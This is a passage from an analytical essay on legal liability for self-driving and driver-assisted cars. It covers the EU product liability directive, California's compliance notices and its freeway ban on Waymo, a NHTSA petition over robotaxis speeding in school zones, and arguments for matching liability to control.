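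The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A court deciding whether a car is defective must consider the effect of the car's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A maker that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This partly answers Matthias's problem, because someone must compensate the victim even if nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine did.

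Makers also stay liable for longer. Under the old law, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably wasn't there when the product went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect came from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update makes a car pass cyclists too closely, the maker can't avoid liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory. A large enough change to the software counts as a new product, which could bring older cars under the new rules.

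Proving a defect in a neural network would be very hard for an injured cyclist, so the directive helps in three ways:

- **Disclosure.** A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumed defects.** The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
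- **Complex cases.** If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can then try to prove otherwise.

Electrek reports that in the Benavides case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data didn't exist, an independent researcher then recovered it, and the judge sanctioned the company. Under the new European rules, if a maker failed to hand over such data after a court order, the court would start by presuming that the car was defective.

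The directive would also put the victims in a stronger position than they were in Florida. A bystander could claim full compensation from the maker even if a third person, such as the driver, was also at fault. The maker could then try to recover the driver's share, but if the driver had no money, the maker would bear the loss instead of the victim. However, the directive doesn't provide punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of what the jury told Tesla to pay.

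Makers can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control, though member states may restrict this defence. It probably wouldn't help the maker in Héder's example, whose pale grey cars hit more pedestrians than its yellow ones, because a simple test would have revealed the problem, even if nobody had thought of running it. The maker might therefore be liable without being much to blame.

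### No driver to ticket

When a robotaxi breaks a traffic rule without hurting anyone, police may have nobody to ticket. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo for an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The company must forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can use such reports when deciding whether to restrict a permit.

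The notice itself carries no fine, but fines would have little effect on a large fleet unless they were enormous. Suppose a fleet gives 500,000 rides a week, breaks a rule on one ride in a thousand, and gets caught one time in a hundred. Its 500 violations would lead to five tickets, which at $300 each would cost $1,500 a week. A human driver who gets a few tickets may lose their licence, and a restriction on a company's permit is the closest equivalent.

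California used that power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to *Fortune*, several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. Passengers lost freeway rides, but nobody accused them of wrongdoing. The state could act without waiting for an injury, and its order applied to the company that could fix the software.

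Federal regulators work more slowly. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists about 1,000 cars and no crashes or injuries. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. Granting it would lead to a full investigation. Some of the cars are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that Waymo has also faced federal investigations, over cars that failed to stop for school buses.

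Lambert was in the driver's seat when Tesla's supervised software broke the speed limit, and got a ticket within minutes. But when the company's driverless cars allegedly speed past schools, somebody has to collect videos and ask for an investigation. A successful investigation could change every car in the fleet, although Lambert's ticket didn't change the software.

### Matching liability to control

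At a seminar in South Korea's parliament in August 2026, Kim Jong-gap of the country's road traffic authority argued that investigators should ask not only who was driving but also what role, authority and duties each party had, including makers, operators, remote assistants and maintenance firms. They should then ask whether each party carried out its duties (설, 2026, *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?*).

Britain's immunity fits this standard well, because only the company can prevent a bad lane change when the user is allowed to look away. China's draft also fits it for traffic violations, except in the seconds around a handover. California's action against Waymo was also directed at the party in control.

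Germany's rule making owners liable ensures that an injured person is paid quickly, without accusing the owner of anything. It resembles Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's proposal that users share the cost of the risks they impose. The rule doesn't match liability to control, since owners may have no control over how the software drives, but the insurer can still pursue a maker whose car was defective. The technical supervisor's position is more worrying, because a person who oversees many cars from a desk could become a moral crumple zone if prosecutors expected them to notice everything.

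The US rule for driver assistance holds the driver responsible for what the car does. This matches liability to control when the driver has time to step in, but it also makes the driver responsible for choices that only the maker can change. The maker can face a product claim over those choices only after someone has been hurt and can afford to sue. Ordinary speeding gives no one grounds to sue, so the driver alone is responsible, as NHTSA said about Tesla's Mad Max mode.

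There is still a good case for keeping supervisors liable. Level 2 systems are safe only if somebody watches them, and drivers who couldn't be punished would have less reason to watch. The driver also decides whether to switch the system on, and is the only person who can stop a mistake as it happens. Some crashes that look like software failures are caused by the driver. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If the maker were always liable while the system was on, it would be wrongly blamed for crashes like this one.

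The Chamber of Commerce adds that if makers had to pay for every reckless driver, they would stop offering features that save lives. Very large awards could have that effect, but awards that are too small also lead makers to leave out safety features. Suppose a camera that checks the driver's attention costs $50 per car and prevents $120 of harm. A maker that pays for all the harm saves money by installing it. If the maker pays for only a third of the harm, the camera saves it $40, and the other $80 in savings goes to the driver's insurer, which doesn't design the car. The maker then leaves the camera out unless customers or regulators demand it.

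These arguments support holding the driver liable, but they don't justify holding only the driver liable. If the software sets an illegal speed by itself, with the driver's foot off the accelerator, a legislature could allow fines for the maker as well as the driver. The car's records would show whether the software or the driver chose the speed, provided the maker had to hand those records over.
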